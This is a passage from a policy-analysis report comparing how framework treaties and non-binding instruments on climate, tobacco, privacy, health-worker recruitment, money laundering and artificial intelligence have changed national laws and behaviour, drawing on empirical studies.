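Both groups also thought Paris worked better than Kyoto would have if it had remained the main agreement, though they were a little less sure that Paris had sped up actual emission cuts. These opinions rely on guesses about what would have happened otherwise, and the officials were partly judging their own work. They gave climate a score of 66 as a national priority in 2015, so they must believe that it would have lost ground without Paris, which is possible but cannot be tested with this survey.

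Changes in the targets are firmer evidence. In *From Gridlock to Ratchet*, Rowan (2025) compared the first two rounds for 112 countries whose targets can be expressed in numbers. By 2021, 73 had strengthened their target, nine had kept it and 30 had weakened it. Governments set stronger second targets when countries that belonged to many of the same international organisations had set strong first ones. Trade partners' targets seemed to have a similar influence, but this was no longer clear once Rowan accounted for shared organisations. The finding about shared organisations fits the theory of peer pressure behind the agreement and resembles Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi's finding that governments ratify labour conventions when their peers do. But close political partners may also strengthen their targets together for shared reasons, such as EU policy or cheaper solar power.

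Countries can set stronger targets without acting on them, and national policies have developed unevenly. BBVA Research's *Do Climate Policies Deliver?* (2025), which uses an OECD database of climate policies in nearly 50 countries since 1990, reports important differences in the pace and nature of regulation. The evidence that the Paris Agreement raised stated ambitions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changed policy or emissions. OECD's *Overview and policy highlights* notes that climate action appeared to be slowing in several regions in 2025.

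### Tobacco: new laws but no visible break in smoking

The World Health Organization (WHO) Framework Convention on Tobacco Control took effect in February 2005 and has more than 180 members. Although it is called a framework, it contains some exact rules. For example, health warnings must cover at least 30 per cent of the main surfaces of a cigarette packet, and members have three years to introduce them. The clause on tobacco taxes is much looser. The conference of members has added non-binding guidelines, including one on keeping tobacco companies out of policymaking.

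In *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019) examined whether the convention had reduced smoking. They used figures for 1970 to 2015 from 71 countries, where over 95 per cent of the world's cigarettes are smoked. Smoking per adult had been falling worldwide since about 1985, so a lower figure after the convention would not show that the convention had worked. They therefore tested whether smoking fell faster after governments adopted the text in 2003.

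Their first method, interrupted time series analysis, looks for a break in an existing trend. In simplified form:

Change in cigarettes per adult this year = *a* + *b* × (years since 1970) + *c* (only after 2003) + *d* × (years since 2003)

The first two terms describe the old trend. A negative *c* would mean that smoking began to fall faster at once, and a negative *d* would mean that the fall sped up each year. Worldwide, *c* was 24 cigarettes (95 per cent range −1 to 49) and *d* was 1.7 (range −3.2 to 6.7). Neither was statistically significant, and *c*, if anything, suggested a slower fall. Moving the break to 1999, when negotiations began, or to the year the convention became binding in each country made no real difference.

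For their second method, Hoffman and colleagues used data up to 2003 to relate smoking to each country's economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development, and then predicted smoking in later years. By 2008 the average adult was smoking 150 more cigarettes a year than predicted, but only a difference of more than 364 would have fallen outside the 95 per cent range. The method could therefore have missed a real reduction of 300 cigarettes a year.

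The world average combines opposite results. By 2013, adults in high-income countries smoked over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than forecast, while those in low- and middle-income countries smoked over 500 more. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that tobacco companies may have moved their marketing from strictly regulated countries to others, so the convention might have increased smoking in some places. They also mention other possible explanations, including rising incomes, which made cigarettes more affordable, and the strict tobacco rules that countries had to accept to join the European Union.

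The result for high-income countries is less certain than it looks because the two methods gave different results. The time series analysis found no significant break for that group, although it found a faster decline in Europe. The forecast assumes that the relationship between wealth and smoking stays the same, which may be wrong if people in rich countries were quitting for reasons not included in the model.

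Neither method uses a comparison group of countries that the convention left unaffected. Such a group would be hard to find because all but 13 UN members had joined, and companies can respond to one country's laws by selling more in another. Without a comparison group, other changes can hide a real effect. If a treaty lowers smoking by 5 per cent while rising incomes increase it by 5 per cent, a before-and-after comparison shows no change.

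A before-and-after design works best when a cause acts suddenly, as when a city bans smoking in bars. Countries adopted laws under the tobacco convention at different times over many years, so its effect would build up gradually rather than produce a sharp break in 2004. Even the check based on each country's own date compared only the three years before it with the three years after. The study is good evidence against a large, rapid effect on world smoking, but much weaker evidence against a small or slow one.

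Studies of legislation are more favourable to the convention. Hoffman and colleagues cite Uang, Hiilamo and Glantz (2016), who found that countries adopted smoke-free laws faster after ratifying it. Hoffman and colleagues also accept that the main measures it promotes, such as higher taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free public places, reduce smoking where governments fully apply them. McHardy adds that the convention helped Uruguay defend its tobacco controls against a claim under an investment treaty. A government that fears such claims may be more willing to legislate if it can cite a treaty in support.

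Both sets of findings can be true because each step between a treaty and smokers reduces the effect. Suppose ratification leads an extra 30 per cent of countries to ban smoking indoors, half of them enforce the ban, and an enforced ban lowers smoking by 6 per cent. If the countries are the same size, world smoking falls by 0.9 per cent (0.3 × 0.5 × 6). Researchers could easily detect the new laws, but they could not distinguish such a small fall in smoking from the effects of incomes, prices and advertising. The convention also has no enforcement mechanism. In the team's later review, this was the only treaty feature associated with larger effects outside trade and finance.

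### How long the detail takes

The waiting times varied widely in the three families.

| Framework | First protocol | Wait until adoption | Wait until it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, March 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 2.5 years | 3.8 years (January 1989) |
| Climate convention, May 1992 | Kyoto Protocol, December 1997 | 5.6 years | 12.8 years (February 2005) |
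| Tobacco convention, May 2003 | Protocol on illicit trade, November 2012 | 9.5 years | 15.3 years (September 2018) |

The framework also takes time. McHardy traces the tobacco convention to a proposal by two academics in 1993, so 25 years passed between the idea and the first protocol's entry into force. Decisions are not always much quicker than protocols. Governments spent almost six years on the Paris rulebook, even though it needed no ratification.

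All three frameworks later gained a protocol, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens, because people study them partly for what followed. The UN convention on desertification (1994) and the Council of Europe's framework convention on national minorities (1995) still have none after three decades. In the earlier hypothetical comparison, starting with a broad text was better only if the chance of a detailed one following was above about 43 per cent. There are too few cases here to tell whether the real chance is higher or lower.

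A later protocol may also cover only a small part of the subject. The tobacco convention's single protocol is about smuggling, which governments had their own reason to fight because it costs them tax revenue. Members still rely on the convention and its guidelines for tobacco taxes and advertising.

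## How non-binding instruments spread

Members of the tobacco convention use non-binding guidelines for taxes and advertising. Many other non-binding instruments have no binding treaty behind them. Such texts, known as soft law, usually have little effect until officials write them into national law, policy or budgets. Some have entered the law of most countries within a few years, while others have changed little except how officials talk.

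### Four routes into national law

Political scientists usually describe four routes by which a policy spreads: learning, competition, imitation and pressure. For example, an international body might recommend that banks check their customers' identities. A government learns if it adopts the rule because a neighbour caught more fraud that way. It competes if it adopts the rule for fear that investors will prefer a rival country whose banks already make the checks. It imitates if it adopts the rule because respected countries have it, without finding out whether it works. It gives in to pressure if it adopts the rule because foreign banks, lenders or importing countries make refusal expensive.

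Each route should leave different traces.

| Route | Whom a government follows | When it acts | What probably happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Countries where the policy worked | After the results become known | Officials adapt the rule, and drop it if it fails |
| Competition | Rivals for the same investors or buyers | Soon after a rival acts | Officials enforce whatever the market can see |
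| Imitation | Admired countries or fellow members of a group | Once adoption has become normal | Officials copy the text and enforce it little |
| Pressure | Whoever controls the money or market | After a threat, a public listing or a loan condition | The government does the minimum that ends the pressure |

To tell the routes apart, a researcher needs data on when each country adopted the rule, what its rivals and peers had done, how the rule had worked elsewhere, and what threats the country faced. The factor that best predicts which country adopts next is the most likely route. Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi made this comparison for labour conventions and found that both rivals and peers mattered.

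Learning and imitation are hard to separate because a country may follow its neighbours in either case. If governments go on adopting a rule after it has failed elsewhere, they are probably imitating. Memos and parliamentary debates can also show whether officials looked at results. Countries sometimes pass similar laws without influencing each other, because they all face the same new problem.

### Broad principles on privacy and development

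Privacy law partly fits that last description. After governments and companies began to keep personal records on computers, Sweden, West Germany and France passed data protection laws. The OECD followed in 1980 with privacy guidelines that contain eight short principles. An organisation should, for example, collect personal data fairly, state what it will use them for and protect them with "reasonable security safeguards". "Reasonable" is vague, but "personal data" is a general term for any information about an identifiable person, so it also covers a smartphone's location history.

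Some governments openly followed the OECD's privacy guidelines. Australia's Privacy Act of 1988 cites them in its preamble, and New Zealand's act of 1993 in its full title. This is good evidence that the guidelines influenced what those laws contain, but weaker evidence that they caused countries to legislate. A binding Council of Europe treaty with similar principles opened for signature in 1981, and from 1998 EU law restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection, which gave any country that wanted to handle European data a commercial reason to pass a privacy law. The United States also endorsed the guidelines, but for decades it regulated companies' use of personal data only sector by sector. The OECD later chose the same non-binding form for its principles on AI.

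The Sustainable Development Goals, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2015, consist of 17 goals and 169 targets on subjects from poverty to the oceans. Most targets have a deadline of 2030. The targets vary in precision. One is to reduce the global maternal death rate to below 70 per 100,000 live births, while others only call on countries to "substantially" reduce or increase something.

*Scientific evidence on the political impact of the Sustainable Development Goals* (Biermann, Hickmann, Sénit and colleagues, 2022) is an assessment of over 3,000 studies by a team of 61 scholars. They looked for changes in how people talk about development, in laws and policies, and in institutions such as government offices and committees. Most of the changes they found were in how people talk. Governments increasingly cite the goals in policy documents, and 176 countries have presented voluntary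 reviews of their progress at the UN. Some, including the Netherlands, have set up coordinating bodies. But new laws were rare, and the scholars found little evidence that national governments had moved money towards the goals.

Governments also tended to pursue the goals that supported policies they already favoured. Paraguay adopted its national development plan in 2014, a year before the UN adopted the goals, and never merged the two. With 17 goals, almost any government can find a few that suit its existing plans and report progress on those. The UN's reviews rely on reporting and encouragement, much like the follow-up to the ILO's 1998 declaration. Cities and campaign groups have often made more use of the goals than national governments.

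Biermann and colleagues reviewed research on the Sustainable Development Goals and found few major reforms that they could trace clearly to the goals. The review covers research published by April 2021, less than six years into a 15-year programme, so it may be too early to have caught slow changes in law. It could also overstate the goals' effect, because some reforms that governments credit to them were under way before 2015.

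### Detailed codes on baby milk and health workers

The International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes, which WHO's members adopted as a recommendation in 1981, is much more exact. It bans advertising infant formula to the public, giving free samples to mothers and putting pictures of babies on the packaging, and a lawyer can compare each ban with a national statute.

By March 2024, 43 years after the code's adoption, three-quarters of countries had enacted at least part of it, but only about one in six had laws close to the full text. In 2020, 136 of 194 countries had some legal measure, according to The News' *Countries failing to stop harmful marketing of formula milk*. Dairy Business MEA's *WHO report highlights gaps in implementation of Breast-Milk Substitute marketing regulations* (2024) reports that the number had risen to 146 by March 2024. Of those countries, 33 had laws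 substantially aligned with the code, 40 had moderately aligned laws, and 73 had enacted only some provisions.

Industry opposition is part of the reason. WHO, UNICEF and IBFAN's *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes: National implementation of the International Code* gives examples of manufacturers and distributors trying to weaken and delay national laws. This fits Goldstein and Martin's argument about trade, since a formula company can tell from an exact ban on free samples what it will lose. Campaigners also had a clear text to promote, but they had been boycotting Nestlé since 1977, before the code existed, so the campaign alone might have led some countries to restrict advertising.

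In May 2010, WHO's members adopted another voluntary code, on recruiting health workers from abroad. It discourages rich countries from actively recruiting doctors and nurses in countries with critical shortages. Each government is supposed to name an authority that reports to WHO every three years. The code doesn't limit how many people a country may recruit, and it sets no penalties.

The WHO's global code of practice on recruiting health workers seems to have changed very little in the countries that recruit most. Edge and Hoffman surveyed people in the field eleven months after the code's adoption, and a majority saw little meaningful effect on policy. Tam, Edge and Hoffman (2016), in *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice*, repeated the survey after four years and got much the same result. They received replies from 44 people in government, companies and civil society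 in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Eighteen were largely unaware of the code, although they worked in areas such as workforce planning and the licensing of foreign doctors. Twenty-one knew of no changes expected from the code, and four did. Tam and colleagues write that a majority reported no significant change. The share was just under half, but many of the others knew too little about the code to judge.

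Respondents blamed domestic staff shortages, the lack of penalties and, in the United States, a health system with no single authority to carry out the code. One British official said that "intentions are nice but numbers are more tangible", and so wanted a monitoring board based on indicators.

An older British code had stronger backing. From 2001 it barred the National Health Service from actively recruiting in low-income countries, and agencies that broke it could lose the right to supply the service, the country's largest employer. The share of new doctors who had trained abroad fell from 74.7 per cent in 2003 to 45.2 per cent in 2007. Tam and colleagues caution that the code may not have been the main cause of the fall, since many other factors affect migration.

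Surveys and interviews can miss slow effects because people report only the changes they have noticed and can trace to a particular text. If a ministry consults the WHO code while drafting an agreement with the Philippines, recruiters may know the agreement without knowing where its terms came from. One British respondent said that the WHO code had encouraged government departments to work together on monitoring the national code. A question about new regulations would easily miss that effect. Four years is also a short time for soft law to take effect. Ten more countries legislated on baby milk between 2020 and 2024, about four decades after the baby-milk code was adopted.

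True awareness of the code may have been even lower than the health-worker survey found, because only 11 per cent of the 393 people invited replied, and they were presumably more interested in the code than those who ignored the email. Other evidence from the period also suggests that the code had little effect. By 2012 only 37 of 193 countries reported taking steps to carry it out. In the United States, the number of doctors trained in sub-Saharan Africa was still growing by 5.4 per cent a year in 2013.

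### Exact targets for the North Sea

The governments around the North Sea made non-binding promises that were more exact than many treaties. At their first conference, in Bremen in 1984, ministers agreed on general aims such as reducing pollution from rivers, according to the North Sea Conference's *Progress Report*. In London three years later, they adopted a "comprehensive and detailed set of protective measures", in the words of the declaration of the *Second International Conference on the Protection of the North Sea* (1987). These included cuts "in the order of" 50 per cent between 1985 and 1995 in hazardous substances and in nutrients such as nitrogen, which feed harmful algae. Norway made the nutrient target stricter by dropping "in the order of" when it turned the target into a national goal.

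*Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms* (Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad, 2006) compares soft and binding rules for the North Sea, air pollution and fisheries subsidies. Governments agreed on ambitious targets more easily in non-binding form, largely because they could be flexible about who took part and which sectors the text covered. This mattered more than the two usual explanations, that soft law avoids ratification and that governments worry less about its cost.

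The declarations also helped produce binding rules. They put political pressure on reluctant governments in later negotiations, at least where the issue was prominent and people broadly agreed on the risks and remedies. In the *Ministerial Declaration Of The Fourth International Conference*, ministers reported substantial progress in turning their earlier promises into binding international and EU law.

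That success makes it hard to tell what the declarations achieved by themselves. According to an early North Sea Conference report on implementation, some of the measures had begun before 1987, and after a few years EU law covered much of the same pollution. *The relative effectiveness of overlapping international institutions* illustrates the problem by comparing an EU directive on air pollution with the UN's Sofia Protocol, a binding treaty with weaker enforcement. The protocol appeared to reduce emissions, but the reduction came from the directive, which applied to many of the same countries.

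Skjærseth and colleagues mostly confirmed the common view that governments carry out binding rules more fully than non-binding ones. Negotiators prepare binding rules more thoroughly, which makes a change in behaviour more likely unless they weaken the targets during the negotiations. Binding agreements also tend to have more intrusive checks, but governments can build those into non-binding ones too.

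### A public list of weak money-laundering rules

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has probably spread non-binding standards more effectively than any other body. The G7 created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it took on terrorist financing in 2001. Its recommendations are detailed but not binding. Most countries are not members but have promised, through regional bodies, to follow them.

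Laws against terrorist financing spread slowly at first. In a talk on her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, the political scientist Julia Morse said that fewer than ten countries had such a law in 2001. After the September 11 attacks, many governments passed laws with large gaps. Only about 20 countries had strong laws in 2009, but more than 100 did in 2015.

Morse attributes most of this change to a public list that FATF introduced in February 2010. Assessors visit a country and rate how well it meets each standard. A country with enough failing ratings becomes eligible for the list, and FATF adds it if it doesn't improve in time. Most listed countries face no official penalty. But banks abroad examine payments to and from these countries more closely, which causes delays and raises costs, and some banks stop doing business there. Local banks then lobby their government to pass the laws that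 will get the country off the list.

FATF's published list of countries is useful to banks partly because one of FATF's most important rules is vague. Banks must look harder at riskier customers, and regulators have heavily fined banks that didn't, but nobody has defined exactly which customers are risky. Banks can easily add a list of countries to their risk models. Much of the vague rule's effect therefore came from an exact list, which FATF could update without renegotiating the rule.

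In 2009 about 20 per cent of the countries that FATF never listed had a strong law on terrorist financing, compared with none of those it later listed. Within five years of being listed, almost all the listed countries had passed one, while still only about 25 per cent of unlisted countries had one. Selection effects cannot easily explain this, because FATF listed the countries with the weakest systems, and these then overtook the others. Countries where cross-border banking mattered most acted fastest, as one would expect if the pressure came through banks.

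The comparison has two weaknesses. Passing the law was often a condition for leaving the list, so a figure near 100 per cent partly reflects how long FATF kept countries on it. Unlisted countries may also have legislated to avoid being listed, in which case the comparison understates the effect of the threat.

Researchers disagree about whether the list costs countries money. Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) found that international banks moved resources away from listed states. When other researchers repeated the analysis with about four times as many observations, the fall in bank lending was small enough that it could be due to chance. They pointed out that banks use many competing lists and can buy detailed checks on individual clients.

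The newest estimate supports Morse. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui 2026) compares money flows just before and just after FATF published its decisions, because slow economic trends are unlikely to cause a sudden drop on those dates. Across the paper's methods, bank and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, and only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss came back after a country left the list. Even if the true loss is smaller, the list can still work, because a finance minister who expects investors to leave will change the law without waiting to see whether they do.

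### Detail, pressure or repeated grading?

The table sets out the six cases roughly in order of detail and, among the more detailed ones, of outside pressure.

| Instrument | Detail | Outside pressure | Repeated grading | Adoption on paper | Use in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD privacy guidelines | Low | Weak, then stronger through EU data rules | None | Privacy laws in many countries | Hard to credit to the guidelines |
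| Sustainable Development Goals | Mixed | Weak | Governments review themselves | Many strategies, few new laws | Little sign of changed budgets |
| WHO health-worker code | Medium | Weak | Governments report on themselves | 37 of 193 countries reported steps by 2012 | No clear fall in recruitment |
| WHO breast-milk code | High | Campaigners in favour, manufacturers against | WHO and its partners grade national laws | 146 of 194 countries, 33 of them close to the full code | Gaps in enforcement |
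| North Sea declarations | High | Political, later EU law | Regular progress reports | Many promises became binding law | Hard to separate from EU law |
| FATF recommendations | High | Strong, through banks | FATF rates countries and publishes a list | Strong terrorist-financing laws in nearly every country | Banks often fail to screen customers |

Detailed rules and public grading do not seem to be enough without pressure. WHO and its partners regularly check the laws of 194 countries against the breast-milk code, most recently in *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2026), and the Global Breastfeeding Collective's *Breastfeeding rates are increasing but improved support is needed* (2025) rates each country on a colour scale from green to red. Yet countries have adopted the code far more slowly than FATF's rules. This may be mainly because business took different sides. Banks in countries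 listed by FATF wanted their governments to comply so that the banks could keep trading, whereas formula companies wanted governments to hold back.

FATF's history is better evidence, because the instrument stayed roughly the same. Its recommendations on terrorist financing date from 2001, and it was already rating countries before 2010. During those years the number of countries with strong laws rose by little more than one a year. After the new list appeared, it rose by more than 13 a year. Countries were already under some pressure before 2010, since FATF had published an earlier blacklist in 2000, and some may have needed several years to draft a law. Still, the list explains such a large acceleration better than the wording does.

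Detail probably still matters because grading depends on it, as it did under the Paris Principles. The Sustainable Development Goals have measurable targets, but a government that misses one gets no grade that a bank or buyer would act on.

A small study of Norway suggests that the burden a recommendation imposes can matter more than how precisely it is worded. *Soft Law, Solid Implementation?* (Soltvedt, 2017) traced Norway's response to six recommendations from the Arctic Council, a forum of Arctic states that cannot bind its members. Norway acted on both precise recommendations and on two of the four imprecise ones. But it acted on all four that carried little political or economic burden, and on neither of the two that carried a heavier one. One of those two would have required a survey of how indigenous people use the sea, which touched on a dispute over Saami fishing rights. The government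 said that an earlier inquiry had already covered this, a claim that the loose wording made easier.

Loose wording also helped Norway do more about emissions from ships. Arctic states disagreed about banning heavy fuel oil, so a recommendation that required a ban would have failed. The recommendation named no specific measure, which left Norway free to promote a ban. Soltvedt concludes that the effect of precision was ambiguous and that monitoring helped by keeping subjects on the agenda. But Norway acted on two of the three recommendations that had a reporting system and also on two of the three that had none.

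The larger cases also differ in how difficult the required changes are. A government can make terrorist financing a crime by passing one statute, but to stop relying on foreign nurses it has to train and pay more of its own. Raj and Foti tried to compare completion rates across international initiatives for the Open Government Partnership, which collects voluntary reform pledges from governments. Only seven initiatives had usable data, too few for firm conclusions, but the difficulty of the problem seemed to be a major influence on completion. Countries have almost eliminated leaded petrol, for example, but have yet to act on most of their national climate pledges. FATF may therefore have succeeded partly because it first asked for laws, which are fairly easy to pass.

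### Laws on paper and their use

The gap between adopting rules and applying them is particularly wide for money laundering. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024) reports that 96 per cent of states comply fully or largely with FATF's recommendation to make laundering a crime. Yet data leaked from HSBC's Swiss bank showed bankers helping clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities, and the Panama Papers revealed banks and law firms around the world routinely breaking the rules. In field experiments, researchers found that banks often failed to screen customers properly, and that wealthy countries, including some that had helped to write the standards, were among the worst.

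This is roughly what one would expect from pressure. A foreign bank can see whether a country is on the list, and FATF's assessors can read its statutes, but neither can easily see whether a clerk checks a customer's identity. A government that wants to leave the list therefore has more reason to fix its statutes than to make sure clerks carry out the checks.

Better laws may still have reduced terrorism. Morse reports that countries with comprehensive laws on terrorist financing later had fewer and less deadly attacks, though she adds that governments already worried about terrorism may have passed the laws while also taking other precautions. Nobody has comparable figures for money laundering, because successful launderers leave few records. Lagarda and Verastegui measured the cost of listing to a country's finances but did not test whether laundering fell.

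Listing can also do harm. Some banks have avoided whole countries rather than pay for extra checks, which makes it harder for poor people there to receive money from relatives abroad. For a time no international bank would do business in Vanuatu or Nauru. FATF's latest round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, puts more weight on how well each system works in practice. Effectiveness is harder to grade than a statute, and Morse notes that officials do not yet agree on what makes a system effective.

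## What international AI instruments have changed so far

Governments have adopted several international texts on artificial intelligence since 2019, most of them broad and non-binding. Banks may avoid a country if the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) lists it, but they do not do so because it ignores these AI texts. The table shows the status of the main texts in late 2026.

| Instrument | Breadth | Legal status | Monitoring | Uptake |
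|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles, 2019, revised 2023 and 2024 | Ten short principles | Non-binding | Government surveys, and an index since 2026 | 47 adherents, most with a national AI strategy |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, 2021 | Broad, with a few specific limits | Non-binding | Voluntary readiness assessments | Nearly 60 countries had worked on assessments by 2025 |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct, 2023 | Eleven broad actions for companies | Voluntary | Companies report on themselves | About 20 reports in the first round |
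| AI summit declarations, 2023 to 2026 | Broad statements | Non-binding | None | Several new AI safety institutes |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention, 2024 | Broad principles | Binding once in force | Reports to a conference of the parties | 21 signatures, one ratification |
| ILO Convention No. 193, 2026 | General rights and some firm duties | Binding on members that ratify, once in force | The ILO's usual supervision | Cannot take effect before June 2027 |

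Most of this uptake consists of memberships, reports and new offices. These are early steps from adopting a text to changing behaviour, and researchers have hardly measured the later steps for AI.

### Ten principles and a thousand policies

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for anyone who develops or runs AI and five recommendations to governments on matters such as research and skills. The wording is general and often vague. For example, AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe" and should not pose "unreasonable" risks. In the current version, "appropriate" or "appropriately" appears six times in the five principles.

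According to OECD (2024), only a few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017, but by January 2024, 41 of the 46 countries that had endorsed the OECD's AI principles had one. The OECD's database then held 1,020 AI policies from 70 jurisdictions. The 46 countries and the EU had reported 850 of these, or about 18 each, while the other jurisdictions had reported about 7 each. But the countries that endorsed the principles are mostly rich, with more AI companies to regulate and more officials to answer surveys. Some, including Canada, France and Germany, had published their strategies before the principles existed.

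The OECD also compared the strategies with the principles and found "significant commonalities". This doesn't show that the principles influenced the strategies, because most strategies promote growth, research and training, which governments would probably have favoured anyway. Governments' accounts of their own drafting are somewhat better evidence, although they were reporting to the organisation that wrote the principles. Italy, South Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD that their strategies draw on the principles, and Japan referred to them in drafting guidelines for business.

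Some governments had trouble turning the high-level principles in international AI instruments into practical measures, and asked for detailed guidelines, technical standards and certification. Their difficulty fits Kaplow's argument that broad standards are harder to interpret and apply than detailed rules.

In February 2026 the OECD introduced an index of how well countries carry out its recommendation. Its 28 indicators cover only the five policy areas addressed to governments, according to the foreword (OECD 2026). Its structure does not include the five principles on matters such as fairness and safety. A government that wants a better score may therefore work on what the index measures, much as governments followed the firm clauses of the Paris Principles.

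### UNESCO's readiness assessments

UNESCO's 193 members adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021. Parts of it are more specific than the OECD's text. AlgorithmWatch's *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021) praised the recommendation's language on banning mass surveillance, which the EU's draft AI law lacked. But governments that use AI to watch their own populations also adopted the recommendation, and it has no procedure for making them comply.

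UNESCO mainly promotes the recommendation through readiness assessments, in which a government and local experts look for gaps in the country's laws, institutions and skills. By 2025 UNESCO had worked with nearly 60 countries, largely in Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). India released its assessment at an AI summit in New Delhi in 2026, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). El Salvador has since presented one.

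In *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American non-profit, treats these UNESCO assessments as a sign of progress. They may well help a ministry that has no AI specialists. But an assessment describes a country before it has acted on the advice. To credit UNESCO with a later law, researchers would need to show that the law followed the assessment's advice, or that assessed countries legislated sooner than similar countries that were not assessed.

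More than half of newly adopted national strategies came from developing countries that were new to AI policy, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. UNESCO's help may be one reason, but chatbots also reached almost every country at about the same time, which would have prompted many governments to write a strategy anyway.

### Codes for companies and summit declarations

The G7's Hiroshima Process, which began under Japan's presidency in 2023, produced a voluntary code for organisations that develop the most advanced AI. It asks them, for example, to test systems for risks before release and to report publicly on their limitations. Since 2025 organisations have been able to answer a standard OECD questionnaire about how they do this. The OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* describes the aim as making their efforts to reduce risk more transparent and comparable. About 20 organisations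 took part in the first round. The published answers let outsiders compare companies, but nobody checks them independently, and a company with poor practices can decline to take part.

The declarations from AI summits are broader still. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed that the most capable models could cause serious harm and that governments should work together on the risks. Governments met again in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris statement in February 2025, even though its broad wording would have committed them to very little.

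The OECD counts the UK's AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, among the outcomes of the Bletchley summit. The Bletchley Declaration did not require governments to set up such bodies, and the British prime minister had announced the institute a week before the summit, so hosting the summit probably mattered more than the declaration. Other governments, including those of the United States and Japan, then created similar institutes. This looks like imitation or learning, but the same advances in AI had alarmed all these governments, so they may have acted independently.

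At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more specific promise. They agreed to publish, before the Paris summit, a framework explaining which risks from their models they would consider intolerable. The deadline made it easy to see who was late. About a dozen companies had published a framework by early 2025, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so before they made the promise.

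### How a definition entered the law

Of these texts, the OECD's recommendation has had the clearest effect on law, through its definition of an AI system. The OECD says that the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use this definition. The table compares the main phrases in six texts.

| Text | Objectives | Outputs | What the outputs influence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
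| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined" | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | "real or virtual environments" | "varying levels" |
| US National AI Initiative Act, 2020 | "human-defined" | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | "real or virtual environments" | Not mentioned |
| European Commission proposal, 2021 | "human-defined" | The same, plus content | The environments the system interacts with | Not mentioned |
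| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | The same, plus content | "physical or virtual environments" | Systems vary |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | The same, plus content | "physical or virtual environments" | "varying levels" |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | The same, plus content | "physical or virtual environments" | Systems vary |

The OECD and the EU influenced each other's definitions of AI. The Commission's proposal for the AI Act used the OECD's phrase about human-defined objectives but added content, such as text or images, to the list of outputs. The OECD added content two years later, explaining that it wanted to cover generative AI. It also replaced "real" with "physical", partly for "alignment with other international processes". The final Act then adopted most of the OECD's new wording. The OECD revised its definition a month before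 EU negotiators reached their political agreement on the Act, so it may partly have been trying to produce wording they could accept.

The definition is somewhat vague. It describes an AI system as one that "infers" how to produce its outputs, and in 2025 the Commission had to publish guidelines on which simpler programs this excludes. The Commission's 2021 proposal was more exact because it listed the techniques that counted as AI, including machine learning and some statistical methods. Legislators dropped the list in favour of the OECD's more general wording. This is consistent with Canfil's argument that general terms cope better with new technology, although the OECD had to update the definition after four years.

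Legislators copied the definition of AI much more closely than the principles around it, but this is weak evidence that precise texts change behaviour more. Every AI law needs a definition of the systems it covers, whereas few need a sentence about inclusive growth. A shared definition also helps companies that sell in several markets, without committing governments to anything. The American act used the definition mainly to organise federal research, while the EU attached duties and fines to it.

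### Influence or resemblance?

The influence of the OECD's principles on law is harder to trace. The AI Act has rules on transparency, human oversight and robustness, which the principles also cover. But the Act's preamble refers to ethics guidelines that the EU's own experts published in April 2019, a month before the OECD adopted its principles. Some of the same people and ideas influenced both, so the similarity does not show that one caused the other.

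Japan, South Korea and Italy all endorsed the OECD's principles, and Stanford HAI reports that each has since passed a national AI law. Japan's law mainly promotes AI and has no penalties. South Korea's imposes duties on developers of "high-impact" systems, with modest fines. Italy's supplements the EU AI Act and makes it a crime to spread harmful deepfakes. The principles are compatible with all three laws, so they cannot explain why the laws differ so much.

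The available comparisons of national policies mostly measure resemblance to international principles. CAIDP's yearly scores give countries credit for endorsing the OECD principles, so researchers cannot use the total score to test whether endorsement leads to better policy. The OECD's index measures how closely countries match its recommendation, whatever the reason. To test influence, researchers would need adoption dates, like those Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi had for labour conventions, and drafts that show where the wording of national policies came from.

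ChatGPT's release in November 2022 makes before-and-after comparisons especially difficult. It came after the OECD and UNESCO texts but before most AI laws, and it affected nearly every country at once. A researcher who finds more AI laws in 2025 than in 2020 therefore cannot tell how many of them the principles caused.

### A binding treaty that is not yet in force

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. It requires its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets out broad principles such as transparency and accountability. Governments can largely decide how to apply them.

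By 23 October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The EU is not a member, so the treaty still lacks all three member ratifications. The Paris Agreement on climate change, which also leaves much to governments, took effect in less than a year.

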